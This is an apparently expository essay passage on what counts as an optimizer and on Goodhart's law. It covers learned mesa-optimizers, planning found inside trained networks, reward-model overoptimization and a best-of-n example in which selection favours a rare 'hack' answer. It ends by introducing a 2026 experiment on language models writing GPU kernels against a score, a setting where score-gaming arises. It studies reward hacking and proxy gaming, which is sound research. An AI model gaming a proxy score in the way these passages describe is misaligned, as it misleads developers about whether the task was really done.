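Small steps also limit which networks training can find. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this *reachability*. A local search may miss an excellent algorithm surrounded by poor ones, because it needs a path along which performance rises more or less steadily. A planning procedure might be hard to reach because a partial one may be useless.

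Natural selection has no single current option. It changes the mix of variants in a population. In the simplest textbook model, variant $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population and each of its members leaves $w_i$ offspring, a number that never changes. Each variant's share in the next generation is $p_i w_i / \bar{w}$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring, and a little algebra gives the change in that average:

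$$\bar{w}' - \bar{w} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(w)}{\bar{w}}$$

The variance can't be negative, so the average never falls. If half the population leaves 1.0 offspring each and half leaves 1.1, the average rises from 1.05 to about 1.052 in one generation. It stops rising when one variant has taken over, whether or not a better one is possible, and only a new mutation can make it rise again.

Real populations often break the model's assumptions. In a small population, a worse variant can spread by chance. A variant's number of offspring may also depend on which other variants are present. If variant A outcompetes B, B outcompetes C, and C outcompetes A, the population can cycle indefinitely without improving on any fixed scale.

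### Optimization power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to say how much optimization has taken place, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by the agent's preferences, find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it reached, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in Y : y \succsim x\}|}{|Y|}$$

Here $x$ is the outcome reached and $Y$ is the set of all possible outcomes. An outcome in the top 1 percent gets $-\log_2 0.01$, or about 6.6 bits, and a one-in-a-million outcome gets 19.9. On the row of nine options, the climber stuck at 7 gets 1.2 bits, because four of the nine options score at least 7. The climber that reaches 12 gets 3.2. A maximizer with full information gets as many bits as the set allows, and an improver gets that many or fewer, so on this measure the two differ only in degree.

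The number of bits depends on how the random choices are made. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means. Suppose the delivery firm's program finds the shortest order for twenty stops, and no other order ties with it. That result measures 61 bits if the random choice is made from all 2.4 quintillion orders, but 5.6 bits if it is made from the plans the dispatcher would draw up by hand and one in fifty of those is just as short. Yudkowsky's essay allows for this by noting that people judge a solution against whatever they find obvious, so an answer that would take enormous luck to hit at random may not impress them.

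Bits also measure only the result, not the effort. One commenter compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many peaks. If the two summits are equally rare, both tasks earn the same number of bits, although the second seems harder. Yudkowsky replied that the measure leaves out the shape of the landscape on purpose, because a problem that defeats one kind of search may be easy for another. Even random sampling earns some bits. On average, only 1 percent of options beat the best of 99 random draws, which is about 6.6 bits. Each further bit takes about twice as many draws, so 20 bits takes about a million. Yudkowsky's example of something far out of reach of this method is shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's.

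Counting bits of optimization requires knowing what the agent prefers, and it is too easy to invent a preference afterwards. Any sequence of thirty coin flips would count as 30 bits if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore requires that positing a goal shorten the description of what happens, including what happens next. He also requires that there be no better description that leaves out optimization. This excludes a coin that always lands heads, because its behavior can be described without saying that it wants to land heads.

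Daniel Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), objects to this last condition because someone who has a program's source code can predict it mechanically, but the program may still be an optimizer. Filan also objects to a broader family of definitions, under which a system optimizes a score if the score is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or doing something random. A bottle cap fits such a definition because it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is just a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Yudkowsky's condition excludes the cap, because "rigid object" describes it well enough, but has more trouble excluding Filan's other example, the liver. Filan would die and earn nothing without a working liver, so the liver makes a large difference to Filan's bank balance. It is also a complicated organ with no short mechanical description, yet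 it would be wrong to say that it optimizes a bank balance.

The test can also miss optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility to find optimizers that make no difference to the score. For instance, a house might have a second thermostat that takes over whenever the first one fails. The first thermostat controls the temperature by itself, but removing it would leave the temperature unchanged.

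### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a wider set of starting states, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the wider set the *basin of attraction*, a term from dynamical systems theory. The definition does not require preferences or a separate agent.

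One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2 - 2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is $\sqrt{2}$. It starts from a guess of 1. If somebody changes the guess to 1.7 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward $\sqrt{2}$. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. But the program doesn't recover if the new guess is outside the basin. From −1 it settles on $-\sqrt{2}$, and from 0 it doesn't move, because the slope there is zero.

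A team of builders on a construction site also qualifies. If somebody knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again, and the finished house still matches the blueprint. Billiard balls rolling around a table don't qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all stop. Other systems fall between these cases. A ball rolling into a valley returns to the bottom after a push, but a fence can stop it. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over fences lets the system withstand more kinds of disturbance.

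This definition doesn't require the target to be the best possible state, so a process that improves until it settles at a local optimum meets it. So does a metal bar whose temperature evens out, which some commenters took to mean that the definition is too broad. Another commenter thought it too narrow, because an agent that wants to travel as fast as possible would always prefer a higher speed and so has no target state.

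The objection most relevant to maximizers concerns programs that do not improve an answer step by step. To minimize $x^2 - 6x + 10$, a program can work out the slope, $2x - 6$, set it to zero and return $x = 3$. This is the best answer, but the program had no earlier guess to improve. Flint's defenders reply that the system is the whole computer. The memory cell for the answer could contain anything at the start and contains 3 at the end, so the computer does move from many possible states into a few.

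This reply handles the starting states better than the disturbances. If somebody changes the 6 to an 8 halfway through, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects it. Gradient descent would also go wrong if somebody changed the function, but it can recover from a change to its running guess, and the algebraic program has no running guess.

### Trying options out, or getting one attempt

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization process. A *selection* process can try any option and gets a score for each, and only its final output is judged. The overnight search for routes is an example. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, and each turn it makes changes what it can do next.

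It is fairly clear how to count bits for a selection process, because the alternatives are available to compare. To count them for the missile, somebody has to decide which other flights were possible and how likely each would have been without guidance.

Demski places exhaustive maximizing at one end of a range. If testing an option takes almost no resources, a process can check every option and output the maximum. If even one test takes too many, the process must choose based on what it knows about the objective, and selection becomes pure control. Between these extremes, a process that filters the candidates once can optimize only a little, while natural selection can optimize much more because it filters repeatedly.

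One kind of optimizer can also contain the other. A chess program is a controller during a game, since it can't take a move back, but it chooses each move by searching through possible moves, which is selection. The search can find the best move according to the program's model of the game, but that move may still lose if the model is wrong. Choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts is a borderline case, because every machine stays available, as in selection, but every pull costs money, as in control.

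### Searching inside a trained system

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behavior alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap perfectly fits the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but it isn't an optimizer because no search takes place inside it.

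The definition leaves open whether the search must return the best option there is, the best one it has found, or only one better than before. The paper counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they "improve the parameters", and planning algorithms because they pick plans that "do well". But gradient descent, a learning algorithm, does not find the best network there is, and without extra bookkeeping it doesn't even return the best one it passed through. To cover every example, the definition has to include searches that only return something better than before.

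The paper's account of the danger leans toward treating an optimizer as a maximizer. It warns that a trained optimizer could take extremal actions while trying to maximize its objective. But a system can meet the definition of an optimizer without doing that, so getting from the definition to the danger requires a separate argument about how far the search goes.

A toy model in the same paper has a similar gap. It explains why training might produce a system that searches. Suppose the training process has $P$ bits of optimization to spend on $N$ situations that each need a different policy. It can tune the policies directly, which spreads its effort over all $N$, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a system that does $x$ bits of searching in whichever situation it meets. The model has training choose

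$$x^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f(x) = x^2$ and $P$ is 1,000, the best $x$ is 5 with ten situations and 20 with forty, so more varied environments favor more internal search. But the formula treats training as a maximizer that finds the best possible design. Elsewhere, the paper describes training as local search, which improves designs step by step and might never reach one that searches.

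### What researchers have found inside networks

Some trained networks do search. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planning procedure or explicit model of the game. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal state could predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box from there and in which direction. The plans changed when a promising route turned out to be blocked, and the researchers could steer the agent by altering a plan inside the network.

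Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a network of the same design builds such plans. Path segments grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a segment hits an obstacle, a negative signal erases it from the far end. If two paths compete at a square, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker. This approximates an argmax over signal strengths, which don't measure how good a path is.

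The difference affects behavior. The agent lost 0.1 points for every step during training, so a maximizer of the training reward would never choose a longer solution over a shorter one. The network takes whichever path connects to the target first. This is usually the shorter path, but the researchers could make it take the longer of two paths. They call the network an agentic mesa-optimizer. It is one by the looser readings of the 2019 definition, though it chooses a path more like Simon's chess player, who takes the first good line he finds.

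A chess network doesn't always return the best move it has found. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) finds that the network of the Leela Chess Zero engine can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) works out which move each of the network's 15 layers would choose if the later layers added nothing. It collects 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move and the final layer replaced it, often with a quieter one.

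A separate output of the same network estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0 percent of these puzzles, that estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 percent of them. The network doesn't use the estimate to compare moves when it picks a move in a single pass, so its wrong choices aren't errors in maximizing the estimate. The full engine adds an outside search that does use the estimate.

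The evidence from language models is thinner. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model already represents "accountant" at that point, and this representation helps cause it to write "an" instead of "a". When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the rest of the line to fit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that many models encode information about a coming rhyme, but few use it to produce the line. Neither result shows a model comparing several candidate words and keeping the best, as either kind of maximizing search would require.

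Training can also produce a search that doesn't look for the best answer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that gradient-based training on suitable examples can teach a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to carry out depth-first search. Depth-first search follows one branch of a network of links until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up and tries another. It stops at the first path that works, even if a much shorter one exists.

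### The definitions on hard cases

The table applies each definition to cases people have used to test these definitions. The bits column includes Yudkowsky's condition that no mechanical description should do as well.

| Case | Improver or maximizer | Optimization power in bits | Flint's optimizing system | Demski's division | Internal search with an explicit objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
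| Thermostat | Improver, for room temperature | Some bits, but a mechanical description may do as well | Yes, together with the room | Control | No, it has a target but doesn't search |
| Ball rolling into a valley | Improver, for height, up to the nearest low point | No, gravity explains it | Yes, weakly | Neither, as it has no sensors or means of acting | No |
| Bottle cap | Neither | No, "rigid object" is enough | No, the water only stays where it was | Barely control, if at all | No |
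| Liver, for a bank balance | Neither | Yes, which seems wrong | The person and the economy form one, and the liver is a part | Control of body chemistry, not of money | No |
| Random sampling that keeps the best draw | Improver | Yes, about one more bit each time the draws double | Yes, while it keeps drawing | Selection | Yes, if the system scores the draws itself |
| Algebraic solver | Maximizer | As many as the outcomes allow, unless its simple method disqualifies it | Disputed | Closer to control, as it tests no options | No |

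The solver is the only entry in the table that is certain to maximize, but it doesn't meet the definition written for learned optimizers because it doesn't search. Random sampling meets that definition but isn't guaranteed to find the best option. Searching and maximizing are therefore separate properties, and evidence that a network does one isn't yet evidence that it does the other.

No definition has won general acceptance. Hubinger and colleagues said in 2019 that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which was one reason it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one. Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's code before running it, and wrote in a later review of the bottle-cap post that, to the best of Filan's knowledge, nobody had produced one. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers who treat the question as one of their core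 problems, accepts that even very simple systems count as optimizers if they settle into a stable state. The researchers think the more interesting optimizers are agents, but they would then also have to define "agent".

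## Whether extremal Goodhart needs a maximizer

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter form, in which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the delivery firm could run into any of them.

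- *Regressional*: selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. If the firm estimates the length of every plan and picks the lowest estimate, that plan will probably turn out longer than estimated.
- *Extremal*: the best-scoring options lie outside the range in which people observed that the proxy works. For the firm, these might be the very short plans that send vans down streets where they can't stop.
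- *Causal*: acting on the proxy doesn't affect the goal. Customers may be happier on days with short routes only because there are fewer parcels on those days, so shortening the routes on a busy day won't please them.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. If the firm pays a bonus for low mileage, drivers may switch off their trackers.

Extremal Goodhart has two forms. In *model insufficiency*, people fit a simple rule to ordinary cases, and the details the rule leaves out matter more at the extremes. In a *change in regime*, the rule is correct for ordinary cases, but a different relationship holds beyond some boundary. For example, an instrument may read too low when the wind exceeds its design limit.

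*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Statistics can correct for noise within the range people have observed. An extremal failure is harder to anticipate because it involves a sharp change outside that range.

Manheim and Garrabrant model selection without an argmax. In their model, a regulator sets a cutoff and permits every state whose proxy score reaches it, as a satisficer with no preference among acceptable options would.

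### The premise that seems to need an argmax

The argument that extremal Goodhart makes an AI system dangerous can be written as three premises and a conclusion.

1. In the ordinary range, options with higher proxy scores have higher true value.
2. The options with the highest proxy scores lie outside that range and have low true value.
3. The system chooses an option with the highest proxy score.
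4. Therefore the system chooses an option with low true value.

Only premise 3 seems to need a maximizer. On the dial, the true value matches the proxy up to 10 and then falls by 5 per notch. A maximizer chooses 100 and gets a true value of −440. The table compares this result with those of some other rules.

| Rule | Setting | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 100 | −440 |
| One-step improver from 0, halted after 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
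| One-step improver from 0, never halted | 100 | −440 |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, searching up from 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Satisficer with threshold 8, picking evenly among acceptable settings | 8 to 100 | about −210 on average |
| Satisficer with threshold 50, searching up from 0 | 50 | −190 |
| Even pick among all settings | 0 to 100 | about −193 on average |

The improver moves up one notch whenever the next setting scores higher. After ten steps it reaches the setting with the highest true value, but setting 11 scores higher than setting 10, so it continues. After twelve steps the true value is back to 0, where it started, and after a hundred it is −440. The improver only compares neighboring settings, but it ends up doing as much damage as the maximizer.

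The satisficer with a threshold of 8 does well if it searches upwards from 0. If it picks uniformly at random from the 93 acceptable settings, it does slightly worse than a machine that ignores the proxy and picks the same way from all 101, because the threshold excludes only the settings from 0 to 7, which are harmless. A threshold of 50 is worse still. Every acceptable setting is then harmful, so even a careful search can't avoid the damage.

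The outcome depends on which option the system chooses, and a threshold alone doesn't determine that. Quantilizers, which draw at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, are an attempt to control it. Premise 3 can therefore be weaker. The argument only needs the system to choose an option beyond the point where the proxy stops working, provided that options there have low true value. A maximizer is one kind of system that might do this, but it won't if the options end before that point, as on a dial that stops at 10, where the maximizer chooses the best setting.

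A maximizer can even be the safer choice. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of a change in regime, the true value equals the proxy plus a constant, and the constant changes at a boundary. Suppose the constant is 0 up to a proxy value of 10 and −30 above it. An improver that stops at 11 gets a true value of −19, while a maximizer that goes to 100 gets 70. Premise 2 is false in this case, even though the relationship between the proxy and the true value has changed.

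### When the error is only noise

Much of the mathematics on Goodhart's law concerns a different situation, in which the score is the true value plus an independent error:

$$U = V + X$$

If $V$ and $X$ both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{2}$$

The true value and the error have the same distribution, so on average each accounts for half of any score. An option that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. The proxy overstates the value of the options it ranks highly, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value, so the best policy is to maximize the score. If the error has four times the variance of the true value, an option that scores $u$ has an expected true value of $u/5$, which also grows without limit as $u$ increases.

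This changes if large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that extreme selection can then gain nothing at all:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

Besides independence, the theorem requires three conditions. The true value $V$ must have a finite mean. The error $X$ must be *subexponential*, meaning that for very large $x$, the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely to exceed $x$ as a single error is. This is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. The true value must also have a much lighter tail than the error, in the sense that $t^p \Pr(V > t)/\Pr(X > t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows, for some $p > 1$.

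For example, suppose one option has a true value of 0 and another has a true value of 3. To score at least 10, the worse option needs an error of at least 10 and the better one needs an error of at least 7. If the error is standard normal, the better option is more than a hundred billion times as likely to reach that score. If the chance of an error above $x$ is instead $1/x^3$, the better option is only 2.9 times as likely to reach it. With this second distribution, the better option is less than 1 percent more likely to score at least 1,000, so a score that high is almost no evidence of quality.

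The theorem concerns every option above a threshold, and Kwa and colleagues note that it could model a satisficer that chooses at random among acceptable actions. Such a satisficer gains nothing from a very high threshold, just as a maximizer may gain nothing from a very high score.

However, this is regressional Goodhart, not extremal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a forum post that led to the paper, classifies it this way, and its technical sequel is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. One commenter objected to the word "catastrophic" because the result is only as bad as not selecting at all. With independent error, selection above a threshold can't do worse than that, because a better option needs a smaller error to pass and so has at least as good a chance as a worse one.

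Selection can leave people worse off than no selection only if the error depends on the true value. On the dial, the error is zero up to 10 and $6(x - 10)$ after that, so the worst settings have the largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) constructs a case where the expected true value falls without limit as selection gets stronger. The error in that case averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, but its tail is heaviest where the true value is lowest.

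They also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the program shows. The measure of satisfaction underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the program, the measure and the user's true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best measured score had a true score of 986, while the best true score of any version was 56,539.

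Dependence isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied a true value and an error that are jointly normal but may be correlated. If the true value has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then for large $u$

$$E[V \mid U > u] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, u$$

They proved this for $a > b$, which ensures that the expected true value rises with the score. Among the selected options, the correlation between the score and the true value fades to zero, but the true value keeps rising. They call this "benign" Goodhart. A vanishing correlation at the top therefore doesn't establish that further selection does harm.

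Small changes to the assumptions can reverse such results. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true value with a normal error that has variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The proxy is then perfectly accurate for the best options, but nearly everything that passes a very high threshold is a mediocre option with a large error. The expected true value therefore levels off as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because mediocre options with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass.

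### Selection by degrees

*Best-of-n sampling* falls between choosing at random and choosing the option with the highest proxy score. A language model writes $n$ answers to a question, and a program returns the one that scores highest. As $n$ grows, this process approaches a maximizer over everything the model could write.

A common measure of selection strength is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the new distribution of answers, $\pi$, from the base distribution, $\pi_0$:

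$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

To work this out for best-of-n, give each answer a rank $v$ equal to the share of base answers that score lower. The best of $n$ answers has a rank below $v$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $v^n$. Its density is therefore $n v^{n-1}$, compared with 1 under the base distribution, and the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\left(n v^{n-1}\right) dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

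With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. Ten samples give 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and 60,000 give 10. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. Without that assumption, the formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, the best of a thousand is that answer and the divergence is zero.

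*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a model that gives a good answer 49 percent of the time, a mediocre one 49 percent of the time and a "hack" 2 percent of the time. The true acceptabilities of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the rare hack the highest score. The table applies several selection rules to this example.

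| Rule | Chance of the hack | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 2% | 0.743 |
| Best of 2 | 4% | 0.808 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.844 |
| Best of 19 | 32% | 0.741 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.466 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 0.400 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.60, first acceptable answer drawn | 4% | 0.880 |
| Satisficer, threshold 0.63, first acceptable answer drawn | 100% | 0.400 |

Best-of-n does best with four samples and is worse than no selection with 19 or more. The satisficer with a threshold of 0.60 beats best-of-n at every $n$, because it accepts both the good answer, which scores 0.62, and the hack, which scores 0.64, without ranking them. But with a threshold of 0.63, the satisficer accepts only the hack, so avoiding an argmax helps here only if the threshold is low enough to admit the good answer.

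A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, by getting an enormous score on rare occasions. If the true value is light-tailed, its average under such a policy may be no higher than under the base distribution.

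A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes a 2025 result by Cassidy Laidlaw that uses a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making rare outcomes far more likely. If the proxy and the true value are correlated by at least a minimum amount under the base distribution, capping this divergence limits the gap between them. The comment adds that the cap is restrictive, so the method is probably useful only when the base policy is already capable.

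### The rise and fall in reward models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimization goes too far. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on comparisons labelled by the gold model, selected answers by the proxy score, and tracked the gold score.

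The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score fits these formulas for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

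According to that formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, the gain would reach zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Sampling therefore takes many samples to do net harm. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. But reinforcement learning also needed more divergence than sampling to reach a given gain or loss, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare selection across methods.

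Neither method found the highest-scoring text that the language model could write, so the fall in the gold score didn't require a maximizer over all possible answers. It is less certain that the fall was extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to answers outside the range on which they trained the proxy. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long. They point out that if the proxy's only flaw were independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising.

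Heavy-tailed noise could also produce a rise and fall. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated that when the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the expected true value rises as selection gets stronger, then drops back to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in open reward models and found that one model's scores for 16,000 answers written by a language model were approximately normal. They therefore suspect that the fall came from a dependence between error and true value, which favors the extremal explanation. They didn't test OpenAI's reward models, whose errors may have heavier tails.

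Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the stand-in for true value. In these methods, no program ranks candidate answers by an explicit proxy score.

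How far selection can usefully go depends on the data used to train the proxy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. For their smallest proxy, the peak gain in gold score closely followed the square root of $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well.

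They also proved a limit for a simplified model in which true values are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the maximum KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1 percent, 300,000 comparisons support a $K of about 8.7 nats, and a hundred times as many comparisons add only 4.6. Selection beyond $K$ doesn't raise the limit on the gain. The theorem doesn't determine whether the true value then stays level or falls.

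### Missing the optimum and failing anyway

If real training never finds the best network, perhaps it also stops short of Goodhart failure. Maier and colleagues argue that it needn't. They use the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* for the belief that training produces a model that actually optimizes its objective. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the error to minimize over all the situations the model will meet, $\hat f$ the trained model and $f^*$ the best possible function. The gap between them has three parts, none of which can be negative:

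$$\mathcal{L}(\hat f) - \mathcal{L}(f^*) = \text{optimization error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{approximation error}$$

The optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best network for its data. The estimation error arises because the data are only a sample of the situations the model will meet. The approximation error arises because even the best network of a given design can't match the best possible function. The assumption holds only if all three errors are zero, and in practice none is.

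The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Like El-Mhamdi and Hoang, Maier and colleagues model strong optimization as selecting networks whose proxy scores pass an ever-higher threshold. A heavy-tailed gap between proxy and true value can make such selection useless or harmful. Since the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, Maier and colleagues consider harmful Goodhart failure a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimization.

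A system can miss the optimum and still suffer Goodhart failure. On the dial, a machine that stops ten notches short of the best proxy score is at 90, where the true value is −390. A shortfall helps only if it is large enough to keep the system in the range where the proxy works. Not all three errors have this effect. The optimization error can hold the proxy score down, but the estimation error gives the system a new flaw to exploit, because patterns that hold in the training data may fail elsewhere.

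*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also treats the danger as a matter of degree. It establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes provably tends to cause a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, limiting capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes, and simple or random behavior is safe. With the dial, by contrast, even a random setting averages −193.

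The claim that harmful failure is the default is harder to defend. Maier and colleagues write that avoiding it requires the gap to have a thinner tail than the true value. The theorems they draw on don't establish this in general, and normal distributions are a counterexample. When an independent normal error has four times the variance of the true value, its tail is thicker, but the expected true value still grows as $u/5$. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if an independent error has a thin enough tail, strong selection raises the expected true value without limit. The true value needs only a finite mean and no upper bound.

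Real errors probably aren't independent of the true value, and this dependence could make matters better or worse. Maier and colleagues reply that nobody can write down the true value of a general-purpose system, so nobody can check the tails. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case more likely than the others.

Some flawed proxies remain reliable under any amount of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that always overstates the true value by the same constant still ranks every option correctly. It also summarizes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, more selection can improve the true value throughout, improve it and then reduce it, reduce it immediately, or reduce it and then improve it.

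Developers can sometimes avoid using a learned judge. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tuned the software around an AI agent using an exact check of the agent's success in the simulated environment ALFWorld, so the gains measured there couldn't come from fooling a learned judge. An agent might still complete a task in a way its developers dislike, but the check doesn't become less accurate as the agent improves.

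Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization, either by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. This can work because the harm begins before the optimum. But it is hard to decide when to stop, and the right point can vary enormously. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared two cases with the same kind of power-law error, equally large relative to the spread in true value. When true value was evenly distributed between 0 and 1, higher proxy scores went with lower true value among roughly the top 1 percent of options. When true value had a power-law tail of its own, this happened only among roughly the top one in four million.

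Someone who can check the true value along the way doesn't need to know the turning point in advance. If they check the dial every five notches, they see true values of 5, 10 and −15, and can turn it back to the setting that gave 10. Gao and colleagues could find the peak because they could consult the gold model at any point. In their experiments, a penalty on KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Developers of general-purpose systems have no gold model for everything people care about, and checking at intervals works only if they notice the harm while they can still undo it.

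## What experiments show when a search only improves a score

With the dial, an improver that compared only neighboring settings did as much damage as a maximizer. Several experiments from 2026 have the same structure but use working software. A language model repeatedly revises a program or a prompt, and the search keeps the revisions that raise a score. None of these searches is guaranteed to find the best program or prompt, and none could verify that a result is the best.

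In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. The models were Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Ten of the 22 tasks came from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. A kernel has to work in many configurations, such as different grid sizes or number systems, and reads the configuration when it runs. The search typically scored each kernel on three configurations. Gallego held back one more configuration and tested only the final kernel on it.

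If $f_i$ is the kernel's speed in configuration $i$, as a fraction of the most the hardware can sustain, the score is

$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}$$

A wrong answer in any scored configuration makes the score zero. In each round the model sees the task, the current kernel and the measured speeds, and writes a new kernel $\kappa_k$. The loop then applies one rule:

$$\kappa^*_k = \begin{cases} \kappa_k & \text{if } S(\kappa_k) > S(\kappa^*_{k-1}) \\ \kappa^*_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

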